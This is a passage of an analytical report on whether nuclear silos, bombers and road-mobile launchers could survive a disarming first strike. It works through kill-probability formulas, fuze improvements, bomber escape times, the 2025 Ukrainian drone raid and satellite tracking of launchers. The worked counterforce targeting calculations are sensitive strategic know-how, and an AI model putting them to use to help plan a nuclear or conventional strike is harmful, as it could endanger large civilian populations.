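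Gronlund and Wright remarked that a nuclear attack without any strategic warning had always seemed implausible. Their reason for doubting it may be weaker if an attacker believed it had a technological lead that would soon disappear. Such a lead would be hard to hide, though. Pimpale's scheme requires about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and would take an estimated two to five years to build. Pimpale suggests disguising some of the hardware as civilian satellites, but accepts that espionage could expose the plan. A state that learned of it even a year ahead could, at considerable expense, keep more submarines at sea and more launchers out of their garrisons every day, so that the attacker would no longer find them at their peacetime locations.

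## Missile silos: hardness against accuracy

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so a silo's survival depends on how strong it is and how close a warhead explodes. Leitenberg (2026), in a study first written in 1985, separates "hard" targets, chiefly silos and command bunkers, from "soft" ones on the surface, such as airbases, ports and radars. Silos are also "time urgent" targets because the missiles inside may soon be launched.

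### The kill-probability formula

Analysts measure a silo's hardness by the overpressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Overpressure is the extra air pressure in a blast wave. In 1983 analysts generally estimated that American Minuteman silos could withstand 2,000 psi, about 136 times normal air pressure. The greatest distance at which a given warhead can destroy a given silo is called the lethal radius, and it is roughly 300 metres for a half-megaton warhead against a 2,000 psi silo.

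Accuracy is usually expressed as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the average point of impact within which half the warheads fall. Reliability is the share of weapons that work at all. For a warhead that works and is aimed at the right spot, the chance of destroying the silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the kill probability is one half, because the CEP is the distance from the target within which half of warheads land. The square comes from impact points scattering in two dimensions. If the scatter in each direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability that a warhead lands farther than *R* from the target is e^(−*R*²/2σ²). Setting this probability to one half at *R* = CEP and eliminating σ gives the formula.

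With a lethal radius of 300 metres, a CEP of 250 metres gives a kill probability of 63 percent. Halving the CEP to 125 metres raises it to 98 percent. Increasing the yield is a much less efficient way to get the same result, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. The equations in Snyder's *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (2024) imply that an attacker would need eight times the yield to match the effect of halving the CEP.

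The defender can respond by hardening its silos with more concrete and steel. Leitenberg notes that this can probably cancel an attacker's ability to destroy a silo if the missile's accuracy and yield stay the same. By the standard blast equation, raising hardness from 2,000 to 10,000 psi shrinks the lethal radius of that half-megaton warhead from 300 to about 175 metres, and the kill probability at a CEP of 250 metres drops from 63 to about 29 percent. But the attacker can get back to 63 percent by improving the CEP to about 145 metres, so less than a halving of the CEP offsets a fivefold increase in hardness.

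The formula simplifies what happens to a real silo. Snyder explains that the blast shakes the ground violently, and that the missile is likely to break inside its suspension before the blast crushes the silo. A one-megaton explosion can destroy a silo that would survive the same peak pressure from half a megaton, because the larger bomb's pressure lasts longer. Soil and groundwater also affect the result. Snyder still considers the formula a good approximation, provided the analyst adjusts the hardness for the warhead's size.

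### From 86 percent to 45 percent

In the late 1970s, new Soviet missiles led American planners to fear losing most of their 1,000 Minuteman missiles in a first strike. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined the calculations behind this fear. The best Soviet missiles had an estimated CEP of 250 metres and warheads of about 550 kilotons, which gives the 63 percent single-warhead kill probability above. If their outcomes are independent, two such warheads have a 1 − 0.37², or 86 percent, chance of destroying a silo.

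That calculation assumes that every missile works. Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 percent reliability more plausible for Soviet missiles, which lowers the chance for one warhead to about 47 percent and for two to 72 percent. They then asked what would happen if the attacker's estimates turned out to be somewhat wrong:

| Two warheads aimed at each silo | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Everything as estimated | 72% |
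| CEP 10 percent larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% |
| Mild interference between warheads | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

No single error saves many silos, but together the errors save more than half. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that the attack would destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the silos.

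They had good reasons for doubting the estimates. A new American missile typically had 25 to 30 flight tests during its first deployment and five to ten a year afterwards. The test warheads came down over Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest air in the world. Heavy rain or snow over a real target can wear away a warhead's nose cone and throw it off course. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, but many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. Hardness was the least certain number, because nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion and there was little test data for pressures above 200 psi. An attacker also had to consider systematic aiming errors, which would push many warheads off target in the same direction.

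But Bunn and Tsipis did not expect this protection to last, because missile accuracy had been doubling about every seven years. They calculated that with a CEP half as large, the same attack would destroy more than 80 percent of the silos, even with unfavourable errors and some interference. An error of 10 or 20 percent in estimating a warhead's performance hardly matters if the warhead is twice as accurate as it needs to be.

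### Accuracy since 1985

American missiles improved about as much as Bunn and Tsipis had feared Soviet ones would. Lieber and Press (2017) compared the American missiles of 1985 and 2017 against the same target, a silo hardened to 3,000 psi. A Minuteman III warhead had a 54 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and more than 74 percent in 2017, after better guidance reportedly cut the CEP from 183 to 120 metres. The chance rose much more for a submarine-launched warhead, from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017 with the more powerful of the two current types.

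Most of the remaining 20 percent comes from missiles that fail. Lieber and Press first assumed that only 80 percent of missiles work, so nearly every warhead that arrived and exploded would destroy the silo. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief based on their article, puts the chance of destroying a silo at about 90 percent, which is what the calculation gives if 90 percent of missiles work. Lieber and Press think 90 percent reliability is closer to the truth for modern missiles.

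They then modelled an attack on 200 such silos. The first result below and the last three are theirs, and the other three follow from their kill probabilities.

| Attack on 200 silos | Silos expected to survive |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III of 1985, two warheads per silo | 42 |
| Minuteman III of 2017, two warheads per silo | about 13 |
| Trident II with the larger warhead, two per silo, 80% reliability | about 8 |
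| The same with 90% reliability | about 2 |
| The same with 90% reliability and retargeting | 0 |
| The same with 90% reliability and three warheads per silo, no retargeting | 0 |
| Trident II with the smaller warhead and a new fuze, two per silo | 1 |

The zeros are averages rounded to whole silos. If three warheads each have a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, it survives one time in a thousand. Across 200 silos, an average of 0.2 would survive, and at least one would survive in about 18 percent of attacks.

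### Retargeting and fratricide

If a missile fails soon after launch and the crews notice, they can retarget a reserve missile to take its place. The United States installed systems that can do this within minutes at its land-based launch centres in the 1990s and on submarines in the early 2000s. Whether its war plans use them isn't public.

The third warhead had been a harder problem because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next or knocks it off course. Warheads need to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid radiation and blast from the previous explosion. Six to eight seconds after the first explosion, a cloud of dust and debris forms over the target and takes about 20 minutes to settle. A particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy a warhead descending at about six kilometres per second. An attacker could deliver two warheads before the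 cloud formed, but a third would add little.

Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely removed this problem. A missile that breaks down usually doesn't explode near the silo, so it raises no dust to block the next warhead. A warhead that explodes on target does raise dust, but it also destroys the silo. The problem came from warheads that exploded close enough to shield the silo with dust but too far away to destroy it, and modern warheads rarely do this.

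The argument is strongest for several warheads arriving at one silo within seconds. It is weaker for a replacement that arrives minutes later, because hits on neighbouring silos also raise dust. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that the dust clouds over silos about eight kilometres apart would merge within ten minutes and cover the whole missile field. They guessed that even mild effects would destroy 5 percent of the later warheads and double the error from re-entry. A very accurate missile could tolerate some of these effects, but nobody has tested fratricide. Retargeting and a quick third warhead therefore carry different risks, even though both reduce the expected survivors to zero in the model.

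### The burst-height fuze

The last row of the table depends on the fuze, a small device in the nose of the warhead. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes the fuze that the US Navy began fitting in 2009 to the W76-1, its most common submarine warhead, which has a yield of about 100 kilotons.

A nuclear explosion can destroy a silo from anywhere within a dome-shaped space over the target, which Kristensen and colleagues call the lethal volume. The older fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far might pass through the dome and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude before the air has slowed it much and compares it with the altitude expected for a perfect flight. A warhead that is too high will land long, and one that is too low will land short.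 The fuze then adjusts the height of the explosion to make it more likely to occur inside the dome. It does not change the warhead's path or correct errors to the left or right.

With the old fuze, roughly half the warheads would have exploded close enough to destroy a silo hardened to 10,000 psi. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the new fuze raises this to 86 percent, about what three of the old warheads could achieve together. For a 2,000 psi target, they estimate 99 percent. Because the Navy added the fuze to a warhead it already had in large numbers, the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hard targets rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent within a decade. British submarine warheads also have the new fuze, according to *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* (Kristensen 2017).

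The fuze also makes uncertainty about hardness less useful to the defender. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the US military assumes that some Russian silos can withstand 10,000 psi or more, while Snyder puts the likely maximum in Russia and China at 1,500 psi. This almost sevenfold difference would once have determined whether an attack was worth trying, but with the new fuze it changes the kill probability by about 13 percentage points.

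### Smaller warheads and conventional missiles

Accuracy also affects how many people a strike on silos would kill. Bunn and Tsipis expected 20 to 40 million civilian casualties from more than 2,000 explosions near the ground in the American missile fields. Much of the danger comes from fallout, which forms when the fireball sucks up soil. A warhead that explodes high enough avoids most fallout, but Lieber and Press calculate that only a weapon of 0.35 kilotons or less can do this and still destroy a 3,000 psi silo. It would need a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, far smaller than the Minuteman's 120 metres. They think guided bombs dropped from aircraft are probably that accurate, though aircraft take hours to arrive.

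Conventional explosives need greater accuracy still. Snyder examined two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the smaller JASSM, which can burrow into the ground before exploding. Snyder calculated how close a buried conventional explosion must be to shake the silo as violently as a nuclear blast that would destroy the missile inside. The lethal radius is only about four to nine metres, measured from the centre of the silo, but the US government says its precision weapons have a CEP of less than three. The ratio is therefore favourable, and the kill probabilities are "typically well above 90%":

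| CEP of 3 metres | Russian or Chinese silo (1,500 psi) | American silo (2,000 psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| JASSM | 92.1% | 74.1% |

On Snyder's most pessimistic assumptions, including a CEP of four metres, the JASSM's chance of destroying an American silo falls to 35 percent. The calculation also leaves out missiles that break down or are shot down on the way. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) answered critics who said conventional weapons could already destroy silos by pointing out that weather or jamming may reduce accuracy. They also noted that the largest American conventional bomb explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon can therefore miss by much more and still destroy the silo.

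The main obstacle is that cruise missiles are slow. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner and needs nearly two hours to cover its full range of 1,600 kilometres. Snyder questions whether slowness makes them less threatening, since air defences may not detect them at all, but concedes that the large number needed to attack a missile field would be easier to detect.

Faster conventional weapons could remove this obstacle. Sanchez (2025) finds in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* that American hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, could be as effective as nuclear missiles against silos if they reach their stated accuracy goals. Snyder is more cautious, because such weapons may carry less explosive than a cruise missile and would then have to hit the silo directly. Which view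 is right depends on accuracy that the gliders have not yet demonstrated.

### What the critics dispute

Few of the objections to Lieber and Press concern the silos themselves. Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged their article in the journal that published it, and Lieber and Press replied, in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (2019). Yet Snyder's later calculations support Lieber and Press on whether an accurate warhead can destroy a silo. The calculations give American nuclear warheads an 84 to 99 percent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 2,000 psi, before allowing for missile failures.

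Jan Ludvik, a security researcher at Charles University in Prague, also accepts that hardening is losing its value. But Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, doubts that the argument about silos extends to whole arsenals. The evidence on submarines comes largely from the Cold War, and the analysis of mobile launchers uses North Korea, whose road network is far smaller than Russia's or China's. Ludvik also objects on political grounds that stronger states have contemplated disarming attacks on small nuclear powers in several crises, but none has carried one out, even when the smaller arsenal might not have survived.

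Lieber and Press concede part of this in the article. They say their results come from a model and are a better guide to the direction of change than to the vulnerability of any particular arsenal. The model leaves out the skill of the attacking forces, the quality of their intelligence and the possibility that the victim launches on warning. They also agree that their findings on accuracy matter less if submarines and mobile launchers remain hard to find.

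### Where AI could still help

Missiles are already accurate enough for nuclear attacks on silos. By Snyder's figures, the larger Trident warhead, if it works, has a 99 percent chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo, so perfect guidance would add one percentage point. The fuze also came from ordinary engineering, although Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of its 1980s predecessor as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon."

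Better guidance would make more difference to conventional missiles. Cutting the JASSM's CEP from three metres to two raises its chance against an American silo from 74 to 95 percent. Both cruise missiles have ways to navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals, but Snyder could not establish how accurate they remain. The Tomahawk can compare the ground below with stored maps, and AI is already good at matching images. AI might also help designers build more reliable missiles, or detect a failed launch sooner and choose a replacement. It would be less help in determining the strength of an enemy's silo doors, because that depends on construction details the owner keeps secret.

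An attacker would gain more from knowing which silos contain missiles and from preventing those missiles from leaving. In Bunn and Tsipis's two-wave attack, if the first warhead aimed at a silo failed, the missile inside could be launched before the second arrived, and such launches would reduce the share destroyed from 65 to 56 percent. The missiles could pass through dust that would wreck an incoming warhead, because they rise slowly out of their silos. The attacker might try to keep them in their silos by exploding more warheads above the field at regular intervals, a tactic called pindown, but this uses up weapons and has to begin before the missiles leave. If the victim launches all its missiles on warning, an attack that could have destroyed 200 of them in their silos would destroy only the empty silos.

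## Bombers: destroying them before they leave their bases

Unlike a missile silo, a parked bomber cannot survive a near miss. Cavaiola and Dombey (1983), in *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, assumed that a B-52 could withstand only 1.5 psi of overpressure, less than a thousandth of the figure for a Minuteman silo. By standard blast scaling, a 750-kiloton warhead produces that pressure out to roughly ten kilometres. Accuracy therefore hardly matters against an airfield, and a bomber survives only if it is in the air and beyond the blast when the warheads arrive. Analysts call the share of bombers that meet this condition "prelaunch survivability".

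### The race to get away

The time a bomber has to fly clear is what remains of the missile's flight after several delays:

time to fly clear = missile flight time − detection and warning − crew reaction − wait for the runway

Multiplying the result by the bomber's speed gives its distance from the base. Cavaiola and Dombey allowed 90 seconds to detect the missiles and warn the bases. Crews on normal alert needed five more minutes to get the first bomber off the ground, and the others followed at 15-second intervals. In a crisis, with crews in the cockpits and engines running, the first bomber could leave 2.2 minutes after the missile broke the surface of the sea. The table applies these figures to missile flights of 12 and seven minutes, with an assumed average bomber speed of eight kilometres a minute.

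| | 12-minute missile | 7-minute missile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal alert, first bomber | 44 km away | 4 km away |
| Normal alert, tenth bomber | 26 km away | still on the ground |
| Crisis alert, first bomber | 78 km away | 38 km away |
| Crisis alert, tenth bomber | 60 km away | 20 km away |

The attacker can respond by exploding warheads across the sky around the base. It does not know which way the bombers turned, so it has to cover a circle whose radius is the distance the first bomber has flown. If each warhead is lethal out to ten kilometres, a 44-kilometre radius takes at least 19 warheads and a 78-kilometre radius at least 61. The area grows with the square of the time since take-off, so every minute the bombers are delayed in taking off helps the attacker.

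Cavaiola and Dombey simulated such an attack by Soviet submarines on the American bomber force of 1983. They assumed that every bomber not on alert would be lost. The last column of the table below multiplies their results by the share of bombers on alert, about 30 percent in peacetime and 95 percent in a crisis.

| Attack | Alert bombers that escape | Share of the whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, ordinary trajectories | 94% | 28% |
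| Peacetime, crews 3.4 minutes late | 74% | 22% |
| Peacetime, depressed trajectories | 65% | 20% |
| Crisis, ordinary trajectories | 85% | 81% |
| Crisis, depressed trajectories | 73% | 69% |
| Crisis, depressed trajectories, crews 4.3 minutes late | 16% | 15% |

A slightly smaller share of the alert bombers escapes in a crisis because the Soviet submarines in the model are 300 miles off the coast instead of 700. But three times as many bombers are on alert, so many more escape in total. Reaction time had the largest effect. The 4.3-minute delay reduced the share that escaped by 57 percentage points, while giving the attacker about 550 extra warheads reduced it by around three.

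An earlier and more optimistic estimate came from a 1976 Brookings Institution study by Alton Quanbeck and Archie Wood. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) drew on it for a reaction time of three to six minutes, and concluded that alert bombers would have a slim margin even against missiles with a seven-minute flight time. Nahin (1977), in *Can Land-Based Strategic Bombers Survive an SLBM Attack?*, called the Brookings analysis of survival erroneous. In the 1983 simulation, about a third of the alert bombers failed to escape, which also suggests that the margin was too thin for many aircraft. The 1978 paper also argued, more convincingly, that submarines gathering close to the coast would probably give the attack away.

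### From airborne alert to no alert

American planners took some time to treat their own bases as targets. In the early 1950s, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues at RAND studied where to base American bombers from 1956 to 1961. They compared each possible base's distance from its targets, its supplies and the places from which the enemy could attack it. Bases near the Soviet Union saved fuel but were easier for Soviet bombers to reach. RAND warned in another report that Soviet bombers and missiles could destroy the planned American strike force both at home and overseas. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) thought the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against a ballistic missile, because it would arrive with almost no warning.

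The air force responded by keeping about a third of its bombers on ground alert, loaded and ready to take off within minutes. In the 1960s it also kept a few armed B-52s in the air around the clock. It stopped these flights in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material. President George H. W. Bush ordered the remaining bombers off ground alert in September 1991, though some accounts date the change to 1992.

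The United States has discussed putting bombers back on continuous alert, and in 2023 a congressional commission recommended planning for part of the future fleet to do so. So far the practical steps have instead concerned how many aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. To comply with New START, the air force had made 30 of its 76 B-52s conventional only. In 2024 it estimated that restoring the nuclear role to some of them would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). After the treaty expired, it said it was ready to make them all nuclear-capable again if ordered, as the military news site TWZ reported in *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

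Converting these aircraft would not help them survive a surprise attack. A nuclear-capable B-52 with no weapons aboard and no crew nearby is as easy to destroy as a conventional one. Barksdale in Louisiana, one of the main B-52 bases, had alert facilities but no nuclear weapons on site in 2017, according to TWZ's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert* (2017). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the air force has also sent bombers on regular visits to allied countries since 2018. A bomber on such a visit might survive an attack on its home base but would be far from the weapons it needed to retaliate.

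Russia does not keep its bombers on alert either. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, writes that since the 1960s Russian bombers have flown armed nuclear patrols only between January 1985 and April 1987, over the Arctic. Constant patrols would wear out crews and aircraft. Starchak thinks runway alert is virtually impossible for Russia because it has too few warning satellites and no radars abroad. Kristensen and colleagues believe China keeps its warheads in storage, in which case its bombers normally have no nuclear weapons on board.

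### Ukraine's attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian bomber and support bases with small drones. Its agents had brought more than a hundred quadcopters into Russia in parts and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Hired drivers, apparently unaware of the drones, trucked the cabins to places near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots far away flew the drones to the parked aircraft, partly over the mobile phone network. If the signal dropped, AI software trained on bombers in a museum could take over guidance. Preparation took more than a year and a half, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*.

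Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, found evidence for about a dozen destroyed: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and one transport. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 destroyed and up to 23 hit in drone footage. The losses were hard to count partly because Russian crews quickly cleared the wreckage. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) relied partly on burn marks on the tarmac at Olenya, an Arctic base. No satellite image or video shows a destroyed Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber.

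Russia lost roughly a tenth of its about 67 heavy bombers in the attack. Open-source analysts had counted six Tu-95MSs, seven Tu-160s and 35 Tu-22M3s at Belaya in Siberia the day before. The drones destroyed three Tu-95MSs and four Tu-22M3s there, but no Tu-160s. At Dyagilevo they burned only grass, and the truck meant for Ukrainka, in the Far East, caught fire before it could launch its drones.

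Several Russian decisions had made the aircraft easy to reach. Starchak explains that heavy bombers need a runway at least 3,000 metres long, that only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have one, and that just four airfields were suitable as permanent bases. The bombers stood close together in the open. Russian commanders had discussed shelters since 2022 but built none, partly because they assumed nobody would attack the nuclear triad for fear of a nuclear response. The one design they had shown the defence minister was a half-open fabric hangar, which would not have stopped a drone.

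The attack is good evidence that an enemy can destroy unalerted bombers without firing a ballistic missile. The escape calculation doesn't cover this kind of attack, because it starts when a satellite detects a launch, and no warning satellite would detect a quadcopter taking off. One truck stopped about seven kilometres from Belaya, a few minutes' flight for a drone. Even crews on ground alert might learn of such an attack only when the first aircraft exploded.

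Ukraine's operation is much weaker evidence that a disarming strike would work. Ukraine could count it a success with nine-tenths of the heavy bombers intact and two of the five bases unharmed. A nuclear attacker would do far more damage at each base, since one warhead would wreck every aircraft there, but it would have to hit every base and the rest of the triad at once. Ukraine attacked only air bases, although Starchak warns that submarines in port could be next. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, in Starchak's view because its bombers had in practice become conventional weapons, used to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine. An attacker going after the whole triad could not expect the same restraint.

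Russia has since moved its aircraft. Satellite images show a large majority of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka and only one or two at each of three other bases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Tu-160s have left Belaya and are scattered, with three to five usually at Ukrainka and a few sometimes near Anadyr, opposite Alaska. Ukrainka is thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, which helps protect the bombers from drones flown from the front, but concentrating the Tu-95s there makes them more vulnerable to a nuclear strike, since a single warhead could now destroy most of them.

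### Dispersal and airborne alert

Spreading bombers over more airfields shortens the wait for the runway. If 20 bombers on normal alert share one base and are attacked by a missile with a 12-minute flight time, the last one takes off with 45 seconds left and is only six kilometres away when the warhead explodes. With five bombers at each of four bases, the last to leave each base gets 36 kilometres away. The attacker also needs warheads for four airfields instead of one. But each new airfield needs a long runway, fuel, guards and, if the bombers arrive unarmed, nuclear weapons.

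Basing bombers abroad also carries risks. In October 2026, after an incident at a base in Britain, the United States called home bombers it had sent there for the Iran war, according to the German news report *Nach Vorfall bei US-Militärbasis* (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, 2026).

A bomber on airborne alert can't be destroyed at its base, whether by a fast missile or a drone outside the fence. But keeping bombers in the air puts heavy wear on crews and aircraft and risks nuclear accidents, so a state can keep only a few up at a time. Better warning would help bombers on the ground a little. Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, expects machine learning to give pilots more notice, but in the calculation above, even instant detection would add only 90 seconds, enough for six more take-offs.

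### What escaped bombers still face

A bomber that escapes must still fly for several hours, through or around air defences. In 1978 the Soviet Union had about 2,540 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers. The Congressional Budget Office still expected most bombers to get through. It noted that the United States had lost only about 3 percent of its bombers in the 1972 raids on North Vietnam, thanks largely to electronic jamming. It also expected surviving American missiles to destroy much of the air defence network before the bombers arrived. After a successful strike on the silos and submarines, those missiles would be gone, so the bombers would face intact defences.

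Cruise missiles reduce this problem, because a bomber can fire them without crossing the border. The defender then has to find many small, low-flying missiles instead of a few large aircraft. A B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. The old, slow Tu-95 would have little chance against modern air defences, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but a modernised one can carry up to 14. Russia says it has a new type of cruise missile with a range of more than 6,500 kilometres.

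Fuel is a harder limit. A bomber crew has to attack or land within hours, or perhaps a day if it can find a tanker, while a submarine can wait weeks for a government to decide what to do. Tankers are large, easily damaged and use known runways, so they have to escape too, and a returning bomber may have no base to land on.

### How much the bombers add at each alert level

Rodriguez guesses that 60 to 100 percent of the warheads assigned to American and Russian bombers would survive a first strike, because early warning would give most crews time to take off. That estimate is reasonable for a force on generated alert but far too high for today's bombers, which are unloaded in peacetime and add almost nothing to the difficulty of a surprise attack.

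Even a modest alert would change this. The 65 American nuclear bombers have roughly 12 weapons each. If the United States restored the alert rate of 1983 and faced missiles on depressed trajectories, about 13 bombers would escape, with some 160 weapons. On generated alert, in the worst case that Cavaiola and Dombey considered, ten would escape, with about 120 weapons. If air defences then stopped 80 percent of those weapons, 24 would still arrive. The escape rates come from an older force with different bases and a Soviet opponent, so the real numbers could be much lower. But they would have to be lower by a factor of at least 20 for the attacker to expect only one weapon to get through.

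## Road-mobile missile launchers: finding them and keeping track

A road-mobile launcher in its garrison is about as easy to destroy as a parked bomber. The attacker knows where the garrison is, and a 100-kiloton warhead can wreck a typical launcher almost three kilometres away, according to a study of American war plans cited in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007). One or two warheads could therefore destroy every launcher on a base. Pimpale notes that Russia and China both keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker who strikes without warning can treat them as fixed targets. In a crisis the launchers leave their garrisons, and the attacker has to find about 198 Russian launchers or 132 Chinese ones, counting only those for intercontinental missiles.

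### Four tasks and a growing circle

To destroy a launcher that has left its garrison, an attacker has to:

- detect a vehicle
- identify it as a launcher and not an ordinary truck or a decoy
- track it without a gap
- strike before it has moved too far

A sharp satellite photograph may be enough to detect and identify a launcher, but it is of little use an hour later. Once the attacker loses track, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting. Doubling that time doubles the radius and quadruples the area to search.

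The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour. The last two columns use Li's figures for China, which has 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre on average. One warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road.

| Time since last sighting | Area of the circle | Roads inside it | Warheads needed to cover the roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 24 km | about 4 |
| 14 minutes | 270 km² | 47 km | about 8 |
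| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 214 km | about 37 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 855 km | about 149 |

Rivers, mountains and winding roads shrink the area an attacker must search, because a launcher can seldom drive in a straight line. A dense road network enlarges that area. Li calculates that an attacker who had to cover the whole circle a launcher could reach by driving straight in any direction would need about twice as many warheads.

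The 14-minute row is Li's own case, in which the attacker fires a submarine missile from 4,000 kilometres away and knows where the launcher is at the moment of firing. Li, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expected China to have about 20 of these launchers. Destroying each one would take eight to 16 warheads, or at most 320 in total, which the United States could easily spare, so Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect them. With 132 launchers, the same calculation gives about 1,060 to 2,110 warheads. The United States has about 1,770 on missiles or at bomber bases, and it would need many of those for the silos.

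Gaps in coverage greatly increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If a satellite passes every half hour, the last sighting could be 30 minutes old when the missile is fired and 44 minutes old when it lands. Covering the roads one launcher could have reached by then would take about 80 warheads. With continuous tracking and a missile that arrives in seven minutes, two would be enough.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

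The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers was in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired about 88 Scud short-range ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition controlled the air and flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Scud-related targets, though only a minority were against suspected mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The US Air Force's official survey of the war later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, rather than decoys, trucks or other similar-looking objects.

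Aircrews saw Iraqi Scuds being launched on 42 occasions but located the launcher well enough to attack it only eight times. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, took Iraq's success in hiding launchers as a warning and argued that a country that tracks American reconnaissance satellites can use that information to plan its concealment.

The Scud hunt is weaker evidence about a nuclear strike than it first appears. The aircraft carried conventional bombs, which had to land very close to a launcher to destroy it, whereas a nuclear warhead could miss by two kilometres and still do so. But the crews in those 42 cases were looking for launchers that had just fired. A disarming strike has to find launchers before they fire, when no flash reveals their position.

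### Sensors since 1991

Lieber and Press doubt that mobile launchers can stay hidden, because sensors now operate from more kinds of platforms, detect a wider range of signals, observe more persistently, resolve finer detail and transmit data faster. Their North Korean example combines radar satellites with drones that can watch the roads between satellite passes.

Drones would be much harder to use against Russia or China. Pimpale points out that flying them over either country in peacetime would violate its airspace, that both have advanced air defences, and that most drones are slow. An attacker would therefore have to rely mainly on satellites.

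Satellites with ordinary cameras are now cheap and numerous. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a commercial constellation of 21 that passes over a given target six times a day on average, with plans for up to 30. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide over land only about 30 percent of the time. They checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 hours that year. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for good conditions. That is reasonable for a few sites, but less so for a hundred launchers spread across a continent.

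Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives sharp images of stationary objects. Ground moving target indication detects moving vehicles by the change in the frequency of their echoes. A launcher that stops disappears from the moving-target display, and the operator has to find it again in a synthetic aperture image.

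Covering a country this way used to be extremely expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007), whose most capable option had 21 satellites. That system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time.

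Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram satellites with a resolution of up to 25 centimetres for $5 to 10 million each. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could. By that crude measure, about 2,100 of them would match the 21 large satellites and cost $10 to 21 billion to build. They would not fully replace the large satellites, because large antennas are better at detecting slow vehicles from orbit.

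Pimpale estimates that radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. The United States plans a 2028 launch for the first of a new series of satellites designed to detect moving targets. Persistent coverage is a goal, but the number of satellites and their resolution are classified. Pimpale believes that a constellation able to track trucks continuously across a whole country could be built today without any lead in AI.

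### How a track breaks

Continuous satellite coverage does not guarantee that a launcher can be tracked continuously. Li examined an American plan for 21 radar satellites, each of which could observe a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. Buildings, hills and trees would often block the view. The radar could detect a launcher less than a quarter of the time on a street lined with three-storey buildings, and would have almost no chance of detecting one on a road under thick trees.

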